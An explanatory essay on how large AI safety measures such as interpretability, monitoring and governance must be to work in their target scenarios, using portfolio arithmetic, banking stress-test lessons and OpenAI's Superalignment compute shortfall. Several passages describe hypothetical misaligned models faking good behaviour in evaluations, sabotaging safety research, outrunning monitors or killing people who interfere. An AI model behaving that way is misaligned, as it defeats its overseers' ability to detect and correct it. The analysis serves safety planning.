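# How large AI safety measures must be to work in the scenarios they are meant for

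## Safety portfolios and the scenarios behind them

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through their own behaviour or through misuse. The companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, do much of this work in-house, and governments, universities and charitable funders pay for more of it elsewhere. Nobody knows which kind of failure will happen, or whether a serious one will happen at all, so companies and funders have spread their effort over several lines of work.

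A company might fund three such lines of work. One team studies what goes on inside its models, in case a future model behaves well only when it is being tested. Another team builds systems that monitor and confine the models at work, in case a dangerous one is deployed anyway. A policy group works on promises and rules, in case competition between rivals becomes too intense for any of them to be careful. Each line would matter a great deal in one future and much less in the others. The company can fairly say that it has something in place for all three futures, but that doesn't show whether any of the lines is large enough to change the outcome in the future it is meant for.

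A *hedge* is a safety measure funded mainly to prevent or limit harm in a particular bad scenario, called its *target scenario*. Its *size* is the compute (the processing power that AI systems need for training and use), staff, time and authority available to it. Money buys compute and staff fairly directly, but it buys only part of the time needed and rarely the authority to stop a product launch.

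### Interpretability, monitoring and governance

Interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal workings. Training produces billions of numbers with no explanation of what they do, so researchers try to reverse engineer the algorithm they implement. They want to be able to detect a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions, even if it passes every behavioural test. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic expects that if other safety methods go well, models will look safe even on very hard tests, which would be consistent with both a very good situation and one of the worst. Telling the two apart "seems nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, argues in *Alignment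 remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that a more capable model can get better at pretending in evaluations, but that it is less clear it can get better at not thinking about the pretence.

Monitoring and containment aim to limit the damage a model can do if it is already misaligned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) borrows from computer security and treats the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be a spy. Containment restricts what the model can reach, through access controls and sandboxes (closed environments in which it runs). Monitoring checks what the model does. A system that takes little compute reads all the outputs and passes the most suspicious to a more capable system that takes more. Researchers call the combination of monitoring and containment AI control. It is meant for the scenario in which a deployed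 model is misaligned and capable enough to do harm, but not yet capable enough to get past these measures. Hubinger calls control a "second layer of defense" that lengthens the period in which a company can get useful safety research out of a model that may be working against it.

Governance covers the rules and agreements that developers work under, from a company's promise to pause under stated conditions to laws and treaties. It is meant for failures that no single developer can prevent. Shah and colleagues point out that if one company blocks dangerous uses of its model and its rivals do not, an attacker can switch to a rival's model. A race between developers creates the same problem, because a careful company that slows down may only give the lead to a careless one. If no technical method works, only governance remains, since safety would then depend on nobody building the system.

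### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its research in March 2023 as a "portfolio approach". It said that even the near-term behaviour of AI systems had proved hard to predict, so it would not rely on a single view of how hard it would be to make advanced systems safe. It divided the possible levels of difficulty into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely sufficient. Anthropic's examples were reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people rate highly, and Constitutional AI, in which a model helps supervise its own training against written principles. The main remaining dangers would be deliberate misuse and the effects of automation and of shifts in international power. Anthropic said its alignment work would then mostly speed up beneficial uses,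 and that it might put more effort into helping policymakers.

In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can avert it. The company's role would be to identify the risks and to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. The scenario covers a wide range of difficulty. At the easier end, repeatedly improving techniques like Constitutional AI would make systems much safer. At the harder end, success at interpretability seemed to the company to be the best option.

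In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable because people cannot control a system broadly more intelligent than they are. The company would then gather evidence that safety techniques do not work and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. In a nearly pessimistic scenario, AI progress would have to halt while researchers worked on the problem.

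Anthropic gave no probability for any scenario and no share of its budget for any line of work. It did say that its programme aimed mainly at the intermediate scenarios, where it thought safety research was most likely to have an outsized effect, and that it expected to move resources quickly as it learned which scenario it was in. Work on pessimistic scenarios can reasonably start small if it can grow in time. But Anthropic also warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot", and that such a scenario could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. There may then be little time to expand the work before it is needed, so it would have to be effective at roughly its existing size. A pessimistic scenario also calls for the authority to stop rival developers, which Anthropic does not have, although its research can produce evidence.

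Some of the company's researchers have since given their own views of the difficulty, often referring to a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic. It has five grades of difficulty, with comparisons such as the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. Hubinger thinks an Apollo-like difficulty is still very possible. At the beginning of 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that misalignment arising from pretraining alone (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) would be a catastrophic problem. He gave 10–15% for later training that accidentally favours a misaligned personality, and 20–25% for training on long tasks in the world, such as running a business, because these reward the pursuit of resources and influence. By November 2025 he had cut the first estimate to 1–5%. He still considered long-task training the most worrying route, and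 thought that researchers had barely met it in practice. The route he feared most therefore had the least direct evidence, which is a good reason to hedge against it but also makes it hard to say how much protection is enough.

Others have become more hopeful. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, subtitled *Alignment is not solved* (2026) "But it increasingly looks solvable". According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of AI-caused human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress in alignment. Leike cautioned in the Transformer article that the field was still working "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman.

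The disagreement over alignment's difficulty affects how large safety measures need to be. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) notes that the Apollo programme cost roughly $200 billion in today's money. If alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme, a research effort that would be ample for a problem like building the steam engine could be far too small.

### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

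Google DeepMind published a second portfolio in April 2025, organised by type of failure instead of difficulty. It covers systems that would match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, in which a person directs the system to do harm; misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent; mistakes, in which the system does harm unknowingly; and structural risks, which come from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems. Their plan deals with misuse and misalignment.

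The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goals, using AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone. The second is monitoring and containment, in case the training fails. Interpretability supports both, but the plan does not rely on it as a line of defence in itself. The paper calls it "still quite nascent" and says it has not yet enabled applications such as catching a misaligned model that passes its tests. The plan leaves out governance, which the paper describes as "equally if not more important".

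The plan is more explicit about timing than Anthropic's essay. It treats very powerful systems by 2030 as plausible, and so calls for an "anytime" approach, made up of measures that a developer could put in place quickly if necessary. It treats slower research, such as work on mathematical verification, as worth funding but outside its main scope. It also assumes that capabilities will not leap ahead of the compute and research effort that go into them, but allows that AI systems may come to automate AI research, in which case several advances in capability could happen in very little calendar time.

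The essay *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* (2026) rates this as the best plan from any of the leading companies but still finds it fragile. It counts eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to succeed. If each were independent and 90% likely, all eight would hold only about 43% of the time. Such conditions probably tend to hold or fail together, which would make the true figure higher. The essay recommends a set of measures that each still work if the assumptions behind the others are false, and it credits the two lines of defence as a step in that direction. This is a fair argument for breadth, but more branches have to share the same staff and compute, and a branch can be logically independent of the others and still be too small to work.

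### Greenblatt's plans: will and time

Whether a hedge is large enough depends on how difficult the problem is and how much time and effort people are willing to give it. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, based a separate scale on the second factor. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations in descending order of political will. For the better ones, it gives a lead time, which is how long the leading developer could stop or slow down before a rival overtook it.

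| Plan | Who is willing to act | What there is to work with | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many states, in strong cooperation | About ten years | Extensive safety work during a slow, controlled rise in AI capability |
| B | The US government | One to three years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months | Hurried work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly makeshift handoff |
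| D | A small team inside a company | Limited compute and little institutional support | The team gets what safety research it can from AI systems and prepares a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | Effort goes into building political will |

The *handoff* is the point at which a developer lets AI systems run further AI development and safety work largely by themselves. Greenblatt puts the risk that AI systems take over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and they compare whole scenarios, so they don't show what any single hedge contributes. The more than tenfold difference could arise even if the technical problem is equally hard under both plans. Transformer quotes his view that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He nevertheless concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff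 and leaders of AI companies have the most influence.

*AI 2040* (2026), a later set of plans from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses some of the same letters for different plans. It recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Its Plan A, a verified agreement between the two countries, is similar to that of Greenblatt, who is one of the paper's six named authors. But its Plan D is an unrestrained race, and its Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects. Its Plan C is to "burn the lead", with rules mild enough to slow the United States by no more than a few months, and its Plan S is to shut development down.

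This later work also includes an estimate of how likely one of the scenarios is, which the earlier portfolios lack. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo discusses the group's estimate that its Plan A, or something like it, has a 5–20% chance of happening. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. If the group is about right, the chance that there is no such agreement is at least 80%. In many of those scenarios safety work would have months at most, so a hedge that needs a decade of calm is meant for a rather unlikely scenario.

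### Placing the hedges

Anthropic's scale and Greenblatt's can form the two axes of a grid. The placements below are rough and based on what each kind of work needs in order to function.

| | Optimistic: existing methods nearly suffice | Intermediate: a large effort can succeed | Pessimistic: no method works |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plans A and B** (a year or more) | Governance of misuse and economic disruption | Interpretability, with time to mature; monitoring as a second layer | Governance: states enforce a halt |
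| **Plan C** (months) | Monitoring for misuse | Monitoring and containment while AI systems help with safety research; interpretability as far as it has already come | A company's promise to pause, which buys a few months |
| **Plans D and E** (a small team or less) | Monitoring for misuse, where anyone maintains it | Whatever monitoring a small team can run | Evidence and public warning, in the hope of more political will |

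Interpretability appears mostly in the upper middle of the grid because it is immature and needs time to develop. In the lower rows, where there is less time, a company has only the tools that researchers finished before the crisis. Monitoring suits these rows better because a developer can add it to existing systems. It loses value towards the right, as models become too capable for their monitors, and portfolios there rely mostly on governance. No protection works in the bottom right corner, where the only chance is to persuade enough people to give the world more time, which would move it up a row.

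That movement between rows makes the hedges depend on each other. A treaty that adds two years gives interpretability more time to mature, and a convincing demonstration that a model is deceptive might help bring about the treaty. A company that judges its interpretability team in isolation could therefore underrate it. It could also overrate the team by assuming, without saying so, that an unsigned treaty will be in place.

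One argument for preparing mainly for the harder parts of the grid is that, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes, planning for more demanding scenarios often yields tools that also work in easier ones. This seems right when scenarios differ in how much time they allow. A monitoring system that a small team can run under Plan D would also be available under Plan A, but a research programme that needs ten years cannot deliver its results in six months.

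### Hedging, diversification and binding measures

Much writing on AI safety justifies using a range of measures as *defence in depth*, which means combining several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says developers are adopting this strategy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same model to divide research into risk assessment, development, control after deployment, and societal resilience.

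Combining safeguards is a form of diversification, and the argument for it is strong when the safeguards fail independently. Suppose each of three layers stops half of all dangerous failures. If their misses are unrelated, only one failure in eight gets through all three, but if they all miss the same cases, half get through, as many as with a single layer.

Current safety techniques may provide less protection together than their number suggests, because many could fail under the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares techniques by the conditions under which each would fail. Inexpensive techniques that barely reduce performance, including reinforcement learning from human feedback and its variant with AI raters, share almost all their failure modes. One interpretability technique has a different pattern of failures. Combining it with debate, in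 which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, would cover nearly all the failure modes if the two prove compatible. The paper describes its analysis as tentative. The analysis supports including interpretability in a safety portfolio but doesn't show how much to include.

A hedge is judged by how well it works in the scenario it is meant for, rather than by its contribution to the total return, as in a diversified portfolio. An investor who holds shares in fifty companies can tolerate several that do badly, but a farmer who insures against hail needs to know what the policy will pay after a hailstorm. If it would pay for only 1% of the lost crop, hail would still ruin the farmer. Similarly, an interpretability team may improve products and publish good science in ordinary years, yet fail as a hedge because it cannot recognise a deceptive model when one arrives. Half the necessary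 resources may provide half the protection, more than half or none, depending on whether the work has diminishing returns or a threshold below which it achieves little.

A hedge is *binding* if it changes what happens in its target scenario. It can fail to bind if any of the four components of size is missing. A monitor with only enough compute to check a tenth of a model's actions will probably miss a single act of sabotage. One that checks everything may still raise alarms faster than its staff can read them, or send them to people who have no authority to shut the model down. An interpretability result that arrives four months after the handoff is too late to inform it. A promise is binding if the company keeps it even when doing so hurts the company. A promise to pause is easy to keep while no dangerous model exists, so years of compliance in that period are weak evidence about what the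 company would do if it had a dangerous model and a rival three months behind.

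## How to work out whether a hedge is large enough

To judge a single hedge, a funder can ask what it would achieve in its target scenario. Dividing a budget among several hedges is harder, because a unit that goes to one of them cannot go to the others, and some scenarios are likelier than others. One formula covers both problems:

*value of the portfolio = the sum, over all scenarios, of the scenario's probability × the chance that its hedge works with the resources deliverable there*

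In symbols, V = Σ pₛ · fₛ(dₛ · rₛ), where pₛ is the probability of scenario s and rₛ is the resources the funder plans for its hedge. The *deliverable share*, dₛ, is the fraction of those resources that would remain once the scenario had begun, and fₛ is the chance that the hedge prevents the harm with what remains. If exactly one of the scenarios comes about, V is the chance that the funder has a working hedge for it. A funder who thinks some scenarios are much worse than others can weight each term by the harm at stake.

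Arguments about AI safety mostly concern p, and a budget shows only r. But f and d matter just as much, because a large budget for a likely scenario achieves nothing if either is zero in that scenario.

### An even split or two large hedges

Suppose a funder has 100 units of resources and faces four equally likely scenarios, with one hedge for each. Assume for now that all the resources survive the start of the scenario, so d is 1. The funder could give every hedge 25 units, or give two hedges 50 units each and the other two nothing.

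A hedge has a *threshold* of 40 if it needs 40 units to work and always works above that. An even split gives each of the four hedges 25 units, 15 too few, so the funder never succeeds. If the funder instead gives two hedges 50 units each, it succeeds whenever either hedge's scenario comes about, which is 50% of the time.

*Diminishing returns* reverse the ranking. Suppose a hedge with r units works with probability r/(r+40). The first 25 units then give it a 38% chance of working, and the next 25 add only 17 percentage points. An even split, with 25 units for each hedge, succeeds 38% of the time. If the funder instead puts 50 units into each of two hedges, each has a 56% chance of working, but together they cover only half of the scenarios, so the funder succeeds 28% of the time.

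A funder may also believe there is a threshold but not know where it is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 80 units, a hedge with r units has an r/80 chance of being large enough. Each unit up to 80 then adds the same amount to the chance of success wherever it goes, so both divisions succeed 31% of the time.

| How success depends on resources | 25 units for each of four hedges | 50 units for each of two hedges | 100 units for one hedge |
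|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 40 units | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Diminishing returns, r/(r+40) | 38% | 28% | 18% |
| Unknown threshold between 0 and 80 | 31% | 31% | 25% |

A funder may not know whether hedges have a threshold at 40 units or diminishing returns. If there is a threshold, spreading lowers the chance of success by 50 percentage points compared with concentrating. If returns diminish, concentrating lowers it by about 11 points compared with spreading. Two hedges at 50 units therefore do better on average if the funder gives the threshold more than about an 18% chance. This result depends on the threshold lying between 25 and 50 units. With a threshold of 20, the even split would always succeed, and with a threshold of 60, only a single large hedge could work.

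Even rough information about the threshold can show which option is better. If the funder learned that the threshold was between 20 and 60 units, the average guess would still be 40, the same as for the range from 0 to 80. But the even split would now succeed 12.5% of the time, while choosing the two larger hedges would succeed 37.5% of the time.

### The case for spreading

Diminishing returns are common in research, where people tend to do the cheapest and most promising work first. They are a reason to spread money across hedges, but an even split is best only if the scenarios are equally likely and the hedges respond equally well to money. Suppose the four scenarios have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and that success again follows r/(r+40). The best division is then about 45, 33, 20 and 2 units, because at that point one more unit would add the same value wherever it went. This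 division leaves almost nothing for the least likely scenario, but it succeeds 42% of the time, against 38% for the even split.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues for treating AI safety as a "playbook" of separate measures instead of a plan whose steps must all succeed. He favours measures that help even if they only partly succeed or people badly neglect the others, and that help more the better they succeed. He names four: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a careful AI company that stays competitive, and information security.

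Karnofsky's examples show how a half-finished measure could still be useful. Companies could evade a loose voluntary standard, but it might still make careless releases embarrassing and give companies a reason to invest in safety. A security team that couldn't stop a determined government from stealing a model might still make the theft take months. A single convincing case in which researchers caught a seemingly well-behaved model looking for chances to misbehave could strengthen the argument for standards. Karnofsky also describes large successes. For instance, a careful company with a lead of several months could use that time to have AI systems do a great deal of safety research. He calls this measure the trickiest of the four, and he discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president.

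The playbook depends on a fairly hopeful view of the starting odds. Karnofsky thinks there is a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows, partly because the first systems of roughly human ability may turn out to be easy to align. If the outcome is already close, a small improvement could change it. He recognises that people who think the starting odds are very poor want something more like a plan. The two sides could agree that the chance of success rises slowly with effort at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Karnofsky would place current efforts on the steep part, and his critics would place them near the bottom, where a little extra effort changes almost nothing.

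Some hedges work in more than one scenario. Suppose the threshold is again 40 units and one of the four hedges also works in a second scenario. If the funder puts 50 units into that hedge and 50 into the hedge for a third scenario, the funder succeeds 75% of the time. This overlap is a reason to cover many scenarios, and here the funder covers more of them by paying for fewer hedges, although overlap is often given as a reason to spread money across more hedges.

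No list of scenarios is complete. If there is a 20% chance that the future matches none of the four, every figure in the table falls by a fifth, except those for hedges that would also help in an unlisted scenario. A funder with several kinds of expertise is more likely to have some that is relevant, but it still needs enough of it to make a difference. General abilities such as forecasting and emergency planning therefore seem a better way to prepare for unknown scenarios than a little expertise in everything.

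Small hedges can be worth keeping because they can grow. Suppose 5 units will keep a team and its skills together, so that new money can expand the work quickly. With a threshold of 40 units, the funder could put 40 into one hedge and 5 into each of the other three, and hold 45 in reserve. If a warning comes early enough, the funder can use the reserve to raise the hedge that is needed to 50 units. If q is the chance of such a warning, the funder succeeds with probability 25% + 75% × q. This is higher than the probability with two hedges of 50 units each if q is more than one third.

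This gives a hedge far below its threshold a purpose, but only if a reserve behind it can be turned into experienced staff and working systems in time. Anthropic warns that signs of a pessimistic scenario may appear suddenly, which is a reason to keep q low for that scenario.

### The case for concentration

Thresholds often arise because a strategy has several conditions that must all hold. If there are seven and each costs six units to secure, the strategy needs 42 units. A funder with 25 units can secure four of the conditions, and the strategy still fails. If a strategy instead has several separate routes to success, each route the funder pays for adds some chance of success, and returns diminish because the funder pays for the likeliest routes first. Listing the conditions is therefore a practical way to find out whether a hedge has a threshold or diminishing returns.

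Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, did this for four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. Their scenarios are:

- Light-Touch, in which private companies continue to develop AI with little government intervention.
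- US National Project, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to gain control over AI development worldwide.
- Threat of Sabotage, in which great powers keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.
- Off Switch and Halt, in which countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and at some point use them.

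They list seven failures, any one of which would prevent the US National Project from reaching its goals. The United States could lose its lead. Dangerous capabilities could spread to terrorists or hostile states. The race could start a war. Progress could stall because computing power runs short or current methods reach their limits. The AI systems could be misaligned. The systems could fail to give the United States a decisive advantage, for instance because nuclear deterrence still held. Finally, the government could abuse its new power, or find that the measures needed to make the world safe were politically impossible.

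Funders can't always secure such conditions one by one, because some of them conflict. Racing faster protects the American lead but leaves less time to align the systems and raises the risk of war. A very large programme could therefore still fail because its parts worked against each other.

The Threat of Sabotage has fewer conditions, but they are narrow. Each side must be able to see what the other is building and disrupt it before the other gains a decisive advantage. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt the projects. Barnett and Scher note that it is hard to predict how long countries will be able to do this. Better security would help a US National Project but could undermine the Threat of Sabotage, so a hedge for one scenario can reduce the chance of success in another,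 and funding both can achieve less than a funder expects.

Barnett and Scher focus on the Off Switch scenario, where they rate the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war as low, and the risk of locking in a bad regime as medium. They rate at least one of these risks as high in each of their other scenarios. The ratings rest on their own judgement, and a reader who expects alignment to be easier would score the scenarios differently. Their agenda of about 400 research questions still covers all four scenarios. Some of the work it recommends, such as emergency plans for companies and governments and protection for the secret techniques that make AI training more efficient, would help in every scenario, so it would still be useful if the Off Switch failed.

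The main bet also has demanding conditions. A halt would have to be global, cover every dangerous form of training and use, and last for years or longer. Enforcement would rely on tracking large numbers of specialised chips, which would become harder if better algorithms needed fewer chips or more countries learned to make them. Barnett and Scher accept that there isn't currently enough political will for a halt. In the formula, their hedge might have a high chance of working in a scenario with a low probability. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of a verified agreement between the United States and China at 5–20%, which is a rough guide to that probability.

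One proposal is to build the Off Switch before anyone has agreed to use it. Much of the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities, so governments that doubt the extinction risk could still support it. If the United States had a long enough lead, it could also pause alone at first and use the time to negotiate, and what it gave up by pausing would show other countries that it was serious. If that is right, spending on the hedge raises both the probability of the scenario it is meant for and the chance of success in that scenario. This could justify spending heavily on an unlikely scenario, but the argument needs evidence that the spending changes political will. Without that evidence, the same argument could justify a large budget for almost any unlikely scenario.

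### Layers of defence within one scenario

The formula adds up the scenarios because only one of them happens. Within a single scenario, every layer of a defence in depth has to fail before the harm occurs, so the probabilities of failure multiply. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) works out what this implies for dividing a budget. It distinguishes prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting; response, which stops it from becoming global; and resilience, which lets some people survive and recover. The probability of extinction from a given risk is p = c · g · e, where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past resilience.

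If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, the probability of extinction is 1%. Halving any one of the three halves the total, but a cut of ten percentage points reduces the total by a fifth if it comes off g, by half if it comes off c, and to zero if it comes off e. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore advise funders to ask which of the three they can halve the most times with their money. Sometimes this means spending nothing on one layer. Once a large asteroid has struck, hardly anything could stop the damage from becoming global, so they would spend only on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies, and not on the layer in between.

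Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest in all three layers of defence, because each layer has diminishing returns. But they point out that spreading money this way tends to be optimal only if the total budget is relatively large. A small budget can run out while the most promising layer still offers the best return, so defence in depth is not a reason for a funder with little money to spread it thinly.

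The multiplication holds even if the layers tend to fail together, because g and e are conditional probabilities, with g conditional on prevention having failed. But it is a mistake to fill in the formula with failure rates from ordinary conditions. Suppose each of three layers fails 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. Now suppose that in 5% of cases a shared problem makes each layer fail 90% of the time, and that in the rest each fails slightly less than 6% of the time. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, so testing the layers separately would give the same results as before. But all three fail together in about 3.7% of cases, 37 times as often. Making the shared problem half as frequent would nearly halve that figure, while improving one layer's performance in ordinary conditions would barely change it.

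Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues did not model such interactions, but they give several examples. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many flights that the planes could not use the separate taxi route that would normally have kept them apart. The researchers also warn against storing the plans for a power cut on computers. Conditions that weaken several layers at once, such as bad global governance, may therefore deserve funding even though they wouldn't cause extinction alone.

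One risk is an AI system that kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. Such a system could cause great damage in one or two large steps, leaving few chances to respond. It could also anticipate and counter people's plans for survival. Unlike an asteroid, a capable system might keep looking for gaps in the defences until it found a way past all of them. Failure rates from tests against weaker or less determined systems could therefore be far too low.

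### Wrong-way risk

Banks use the term *wrong-way risk* for cases where the scenario a hedge is meant to protect against also weakens the hedge. The bond insurers of the 2008 financial crisis are a well-documented example.

Nearly all of these companies had the highest credit rating, and they had traditionally insured only the bonds of American cities and states. In the 2000s they also began to insure securities built from bundles of mortgages, many of them loans to people with poor credit. Banks that held the securities bought this insurance as a hedge. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, the securities lost value and the insurers owed far more than they could pay. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, gives this as a case of wrong-way risk that banks' stress tests had missed in its guidelines, *Principles for sound stress testing practices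 and supervision* (2009).

ISDA's *Counterparty Credit Risk Management in the US Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives Markets* (2011), a study by the derivatives industry's trade association, shows how the loss arose. Suppose a bank held $5 billion of insured securities and their value fell to $3 billion. The insurance would be worth $2 billion on paper. If the bank judged that the insurer's weakness reduced this by three quarters, it would have $500 million of protection left, a deliverable share of 25%. The real figures could be similar. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS cancelled insurance with a market value of $6.6 billion in return for about $2 billion, or 30%. ISDA estimated that such reductions came to about $54 billion across twelve large banks between 2007 and 2010.

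Because their high ratings made them seem secure, the insurers could also generally refuse to provide the usual safeguard of collateral, meaning assets the banks could claim if an insurer failed to pay. Some contracts required collateral only after rating agencies had downgraded the insurer several times, and by then the amount demanded would have been large enough to ruin it.

In June 2008 two of the largest insurers, Ambac and MBIA, lost their top ratings from Standard & Poor's. According to *Ambac, MBIA finally succumb to S&P downgrade, Moody's to follow suit*, the yearly cost of insuring $100 of Ambac's own debt against default rose from about $9.60 to $15.90 within a week. Banks could not easily buy new protection either. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2008) observed that most of the insurers had stopped covering such securities.

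ISDA points out that the banks would have lost more without the insurance, because the insurers absorbed some of the losses. But this comparison is between banks with the same holdings. A bank that bought more mortgage securities because it felt insured could have ended up worse off than a bank with no insurance and fewer securities. An AI safety measure could have the same effect if a company relied on it to justify deploying a more dangerous model.

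AI safety measures face wrong-way risk when the same thing causes both the danger and the loss of resources. A company that is about to be overtaken by a rival has more reason to cut corners and to move processors and engineers from safety work to its next product. Suppose this halves the deliverable share of every hedge in the worked example.

| How success depends on resources | 25 units planned for each of four hedges | 50 units planned for each of two hedges | 100 units planned for one hedge |
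|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 40 units | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Diminishing returns, r/(r+40) | 24% | 19% | 14% |
| Unknown threshold between 0 and 80 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

With diminishing returns, the even split still does best, though its chance of success falls from 38% to 24%. With a threshold at 40, the chance of success for two hedges at 50 falls from 50% to zero, because each now delivers only 25 units. Only a single hedge planned at 80 units or more still reaches the threshold. A funder who looked only at the planned budget would have chosen a division that is the best in the first table but one of the worst in the second.

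### Reverse stress testing

In an ordinary stress test, a bank chooses a bad event, such as a recession, and estimates how much it would lose. Before 2008, banks chose events that were too mild. According to the Basel Committee, their "severe" scenarios typically produced estimated losses of no more than one quarter's earnings, and senior managers often dismissed worse scenarios as implausible. In a *reverse stress test*, the bank assumes that it has failed and asks what could have caused the failure.

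The Basel Committee describes how the method could have exposed the problem with the bond insurers. A bank with large holdings of complex securities would first have asked what could cause widespread losses on them. It would then have asked whether its hedges would still work in that situation, when the market had few buyers and the companies on the other side of its contracts were weaker. Because the bank starts by assuming the failure, it doesn't have to argue about whether the event is likely enough to consider.

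The Basel Committee's current guidelines, *Stress testing* (2026), still describe reverse stress tests as a way for banks to find their core vulnerabilities. Britain's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2023), requires the firms covered by its rules to test their business plans to failure.

The 2009 guidelines also tell supervisors to ask whether the actions a bank says it would take in a crisis would be feasible under stress, and whether the bank "will realistically be willing to carry them out". Both questions apply to AI hedges, and the second applies especially to promises to pause. The Basel Committee adds that many institutions may try to protect themselves in the same way at once. Several AI companies could likewise all need the same few outside experts in the same month.

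A company could run such a test on its monitoring by assuming that a misaligned model had sabotaged its safety research for two months and nobody had stopped it. Its staff would then ask which of the four components of size had run short. A product launch, for instance, might have taken some of the monitoring compute and alarm reviewers, and the model might have worked too fast for the remaining monitoring to keep up.

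Suppose the company estimates that 80% of the planned compute would still be available, along with 50% of the staff, 25% of the time and all of the authority. If the hedge needs the four in fixed proportions, the shortage of time limits how much of the others it can use, and its deliverable share is 25%. The estimates would be rough, and the test does not measure how probable the failure is. The Basel Committee found that banks' estimates of the probability of extreme events were unreliable, even though banks have records of past crises. AI companies have far less experience, but they can at least use the test to find out which component would run short.

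The deliverable share affects what the company should buy. With a threshold of 40 units and a deliverable share of 25%, the company would have to plan for 160 units, more than the whole budget in the worked example. More compute would not help, because time is the scarce component. The company might instead slow the model down so that reviewers could finish their checks before its actions took effect, and protect the reviewers and their processors from the demands of a launch. If these measures raised the deliverable share to 80%, a planned size of 50 units would be enough, and the budget could again cover two hedges that work.

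## Compute for safety research: OpenAI's 2023 promise and Anthropic's 2026 figure

Outsiders can check a company's compute more easily than they can check its staff's time or authority. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. In 2023, OpenAI promised safety 20% of the compute it had secured by a certain date. In 2026, Anthropic measured that about 6% of the research compute it used in a certain week went to safety. Because these are shares of different totals, OpenAI's 20% may well be the smaller commitment.

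### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who is now at Anthropic. OpenAI said it did not yet have a way to stop such a system from "going rogue" and wanted to solve the problem within four years. It promised the effort 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", to be used over those four years.

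The team never got close to this, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. Its compute came from the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget rounds, but senior managers routinely turned the team's requests down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to requests for comment. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

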